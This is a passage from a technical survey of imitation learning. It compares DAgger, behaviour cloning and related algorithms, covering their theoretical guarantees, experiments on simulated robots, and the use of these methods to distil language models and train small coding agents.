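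Asking the expert doesn't help when the learner can't reach the states it needs to ask about. Suppose one run in n starts in a rare state and stays there, and the two candidate experts choose different actions in it. Each wrong action adds 1 to the loss. After n runs, there is about a 37% chance that the learner has never seen the rare state and has to guess, so its expected extra loss is about 0.18 × T/n whether or not it can ask the expert.

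DAgger's own guarantee in this setting is of order uT ln|Π|/n, where u is the recoverability constant. This is no better than cloning's R ln|Π|/n unless u is below R/T, which is at most 1. The result is about guarantees that hold for every policy class, though, and interaction can help a lot with particular ones:

- With separate policies for each decision, a version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss has an extra cost of order u ln|Π|/n, so u takes the place of R.
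- An expert's first action may be random and very complicated while its second is simple. DAgger can ignore the first action and learn to correct its consequences at the second, which takes a handful of runs. Cloning has to learn the complicated part too.
- Some state may reveal which of the candidate experts is the true one. If the expert never goes there, neither cloning nor DAgger finds it, but a learner that explores on purpose needs only a few runs.

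Foster and colleagues admit that the last two constructions are somewhat contrived. They also expect interaction to help in practice for reasons their analysis leaves out, such as the policy class not containing the expert.

### Paying for labels one at a time

The comparison above counts runs, and it treats a run of 1,000 labelled states as one unit. Li and Zhang, in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), counted labelled states instead, and this reverses the conclusion when mistakes are cheap to correct. Their algorithm, Stagger, is DAgger with one label per round:

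1. Run the current policy and pick one of the visited states at random.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in that state.
3. Update the policy with an online learner that uses the logarithmic loss.
4. After N rounds, return the mixture policy.

If the expert is deterministic and in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + uT × (ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N

With T = R = 100, u = 2, ln|Π| = 100 and a budget of 20,000 labels, Stagger's extra cost is at most about 1.1. The same labels would cover 200 demonstrations, and cloning's bound would then be around 50, even without its constant factor.

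Labels from one run are often less informative than the same number of labels from separate runs, because neighbouring states resemble one another. A learner that stays in the rare state for 100 decisions gets the same answer 100 times. Stagger collects one label per run, so its N labels are independent. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, because 20,000 labels now come from 20,000 runs. But someone has to carry out those runs, and Li and Zhang's analysis doesn't count that work.

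An interactive label usually costs more than a recorded one, since the expert must judge an unfamiliar situation out of context. If an interactive label costs C times as much, Stagger has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, which is 50 in the example. The advantage disappears beside a cliff, where u is close to R and R/u is therefore close to 1.

Li and Zhang compared Stagger with cloning on four simulated robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), with 1,000 decisions per run and ten repetitions. On several of them, Stagger matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels. Stagger looked worthwhile on Walker2D even at C = 3, but the gains on Ant and Hopper were smaller.

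The cloned policies in these tests learned from very few runs, with labels given in order along the expert's runs. In the follow-up experiment described below, the budget was 400 labels for Ant and Hopper and 1,200 for the other two. A budget of 400 covers less than half of one expert run, while Stagger would have spread the same labels over 400 runs. The experiments therefore support spreading labels out, but they don't meet the theorem's assumption of discrete actions, as Li and Zhang acknowledge.

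### Starting from demonstrations

A learner often already has some demonstrations. Warm-Stagger, from the same paper, discards every policy that contradicts them and then runs Stagger on the rest. Its bound matches Stagger's and is at most a factor of T worse than cloning's.

Combining demonstrations with asking the expert can also be much better than using either alone. Li and Zhang's example is a road along a cliff. In each state on the road, only one action keeps the car on it, and any other sends it over the edge for good. Occasionally the car slips onto a safe slope, from which the expert returns to the road. A wrong action on the slope takes the car to a rest area, where it stays until it finds the way out. The expert never enters the rest area.

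Cloning never learns the way out of the rest area, so it must know the right action in almost every state on the slope. Stagger wastes most of its labels because its early policies drive off the cliff. Warm-Stagger learns the road from demonstrations and needs only a few labels to learn to leave the rest area. With S states, cloning still has an extra cost of order T after a number of runs proportional to S, as does Stagger after a number of labels proportional to TS. Warm-Stagger matches the expert with roughly S/T runs and a constant number of labels.

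In a simulation with 200 road states, 1,000 slope states and T = 100, starting from 800 recorded decisions clearly beat both single-source methods at equal cost. Starting from 200 didn't teach the learner the whole road, so it still had to explore. On the four robots, Li and Zhang spent an eighth, a quarter or half of the budget on demonstrations. When the two kinds of label cost the same, Warm-Stagger performed about as well as Stagger, and better on Ant. When interactive labels cost twice as much, a suitable split beat both alternatives, though the theory doesn't specify which split to use.

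### When the class doesn't contain the expert

All the results so far in this section assume that the class contains the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without this assumption, cloning's guarantee depends on the horizon again. They measure error by the *squared Hellinger distance* between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs, which is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. If this distance is ε² and each whole run gets a score between 0 and 1, the learner's and the expert's average scores differ by at most ε.

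In some problems, the best policy in the class has an error of ε², while cloning with the logarithmic loss produces a policy with an error of order ε²T. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the best policy loses at most 1% of the score, but the cloned policy may lose on the order of 10%.

Minimizing the loss can lead to the wrong policy, as in this example with made-up numbers. The expert is deterministic and T is 100. Policy A copies the expert exactly in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it gives the expert's action a probability of 50% at every decision. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 99.4% at every decision in every run.

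| | Average log loss per run | Runs with at least one departure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.69 | 1% |
| Policy B | 0.60 | 45% |

Cloning selects B because the logarithmic loss penalizes A for each of the 100 decisions in a bad run, even though the run may already have failed once A first departed from the expert's actions.

A less familiar method, the *ρ-estimator*, avoids the problem. It compares policies on whole runs and limits how much any single run counts. Its error is at most a constant times that of the best policy in the class, and the constant doesn't depend on T. It needs only demonstrations, but it has to test each policy against every other one, which is impractical for large classes.

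Rohatgi and colleagues then showed that a better training loss isn't enough if the learner fixes its behaviour one decision at a time. For every such method, there are problems on which its error is at least of order T times the best possible. This is true even of forward training, which asks the expert, so interaction alone doesn't remove the factor of T. In the problems used for the proof, however, the best policy's error is only 2^(−T), so nobody knows whether the factor is unavoidable when the policy class is wrong by a realistic amount. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant, even for a simple class of linear models.

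### Practising instead of asking

A learner that can't copy the expert everywhere has to find out which of its mistakes matter. GUITAR, an algorithm by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, does this by acting in the environment, without further help from the expert. It alternates between finding a reward function that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's and improving the policy under that reward. To make the search manageable, it starts the learner's practice runs from chosen states instead of the usual start, which requires a system that can be placed in those states.

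Their guarantee replaces the requirement that the class contain the expert with one they call *reward-agnostic policy completeness*. Let A_r^π(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s, meaning the extra reward that it earns under reward function r compared with π's own choice, if π makes all later decisions. The completeness error ε_Π is the largest value, over all policies π and reward functions r in their classes, of

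E[ max over a of A_r^π(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π of E[ A_r^π(s, π′(s)) ], with s drawn from the expert's states

The first term is the most that any choice of actions could improve on π at a single decision, and the second is the most that the policy class can improve on it. A policy class can therefore have a small error without containing the expert, if it always allows some action that is nearly as good. That action must be nearly as good under every reward function in the reward class. If an expert passes obstacles on the left and the learner can only pass them on the right, the error is small unless the reward class includes a reward for keeping left.

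With unlimited demonstrations, the learner's shortfall after n rounds is at most

T·ε_Π + T²·ε_opt + T√(ln|ℛ| / n)

where ε_opt is the error of the policy search and |ℛ| is the number of reward functions. More computation shrinks the last two terms. The first stays, and it is linear in T only if ε_Π doesn't itself grow with T. It can be as large as T. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also point out that their condition overlooks whether any policy can recover from a mistake, so it can miss the danger of a cliff.

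The choice of starting states mattered in their experiments. In one, a simulated four-legged ant had to cross a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. In another version, a time limit kept the ant from reaching the second half of the maze. They compared practice from the normal start, from the expert's states, and from states visited by the best policy the learner could represent. Starting from that policy's states led to faster learning than starting from the expert's states, and only this approach solved the more severely misspecified version.

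They also changed the limb lengths and joint ranges of simulated robots, so that a learner couldn't be placed in the expert's states. Starting the learner in states visited by a good policy for the altered body again sped up learning, and cloning consistently did badly. These tests show that the starting states can matter a lot. But the useful states came from the best policy available to the learner, which nobody would know in advance in practice.

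### Distillation of language models

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and ordinary training on existing text is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. *Distillation* trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from responses the teacher wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, much as DAgger's expert labels the states the learner visits.

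*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) overstates the problem when it restates the quadratic bound for this setting. According to the paper, if the student's distribution differs from the teacher's by at most ε at each of L steps on the teacher's own text, the distance between their distributions over whole responses can grow with L²ε. The chain of hybrids limits this distance to Lε, and the second factor of L appears only if each step has a separate cost. An answer to a maths question has a single score, so R is 1.

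We might therefore expect off-policy distillation to be hard to beat on such tasks, and a controlled comparison supports this. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into one with about a billion parameters, using medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They separately varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses, which loss the student minimised and how fast it learned. Averaged over the tasks, the best accuracy was 72% with the student's responses and 73% with the teacher's.

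The loss made more difference. The usual (*forward*) KL divergence gave 71–73% in every setting. The reverse KL divergence gave 35–72% and worked better on the student's own responses. On-policy data still improved performance on harder versions of the arithmetic task with either loss, but the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

A language model acting as the teacher can also give poor advice. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that some stronger teachers taught a small student less effectively than weaker ones, because their token-by-token signals didn't distinguish the student's right answers from its wrong ones.

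Interaction can be essential in other cases, such as when the expert's demonstrations contain noise. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Sriraman and colleagues that matching the noise-free expert can take a number of recorded runs that grows exponentially with the horizon, while an on-policy learner that knows the form of the noise needs only a polynomial number.

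### DAgger for coding agents

The case for interaction is stronger when a model works as an agent, since each action changes what the environment returns. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fix bugs in real software projects. The models read files, edited code and ran commands over many turns, and automatic tests then checked whether the fix worked. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same developer.

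Data collection follows DAgger, with each whole turn treated as one decision and the teacher taking a share of turns that falls towards zero. The student trains on the teacher's version of every turn using the logarithmic loss. In a variant named after AggreVaTe, the student takes the first turns and the teacher finishes the run. The variant borrows only AggreVaTe's data collection method, because the student still learns from the teacher's actions and not from their costs.

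The training tasks came from a collection of 2,338 bugs, and the main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues of which 466 ran on the researchers' system. These are the percentages that each model solved:

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
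| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The lead over cloning is 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger. The lead over on-policy distillation is 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 bugs. If the results were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be almost three points, so neither comparison is conclusive alone, though both favor the same method. The reinforcement learning baseline's low score is hard to interpret because it trained on only 293 tasks.

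Li and colleagues also tested this explanation more directly by letting the 4B student act alone and measuring how far its token probabilities were from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With cloning, the reverse KL divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. We would expect this if the cloned student kept improving in the states the teacher visits while drifting into others.

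DAgger's advantage over on-policy distillation was largest early in training. After about 3,000 samples, DAgger solved 20% of a 100-task subset, compared with 13% for distillation. An untrained student gets lost quickly, as Stagger's early policies did at the cliff, and the teacher's turns keep the first runs productive.

The paper also classifies the remaining failures, but some of the percentages are based on too few runs to mean much. For example, only about seven of the distilled model's runs (1.5%) ended without a submitted fix, and 44.3% of those were repetitive loops.

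### Which assumptions hold for language models

Several of the conditions fit language models well. The same network produces every token, so one policy makes all the decisions. A task with a pass-or-fail test has R = 1. The teacher and the student see the same text, so the teacher, unlike Mario's expert, has no hidden information. The teacher is a program, so it can label any state at any time. Writing a turn for the student's situation takes about as much compute as writing one for a demonstration, so C is close to 1.

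The class almost certainly doesn't contain the expert, because the student is several times smaller than the teacher. So neither Li and Zhang's theorem nor the horizon-free bound of Foster and colleagues applies to these students. Teachers also usually choose tokens at random, so even a student that could match its teacher would learn at the slower rate. Even without these problems, the bound for cloning would be too loose to use. If a model has 4 billion weights of 32 bits each, ln|Π| is about 89 billion, and with R = 1 the bound would guarantee nothing until the learner had more than 700 billion demonstrations. In practice a pretrained student needs far fewer, and the size of its class doesn't explain why.

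DAgger's theorems don't assume that the expert is in the class, but they do assume low regret, which is unproven for deep networks. The bound uTε also depends on what counts as one action. Two models almost never write an identical turn, so if each turn is one action, they disagree nearly all the time and the bound guarantees nothing. If each token is one action, ε can be small, but T is in the thousands.

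The least certain quantity is u. With a pass-or-fail test, u is at most 1, and interaction has a clear theoretical advantage only if u is much smaller, meaning the teacher can still complete the task after any one bad action by the student. A coding agent can often undo a bad edit. But Di and colleagues cite evidence that a teacher's guidance becomes less effective as the student's own text gets longer, and u is large if the teacher can't continue well from the student's mistakes.
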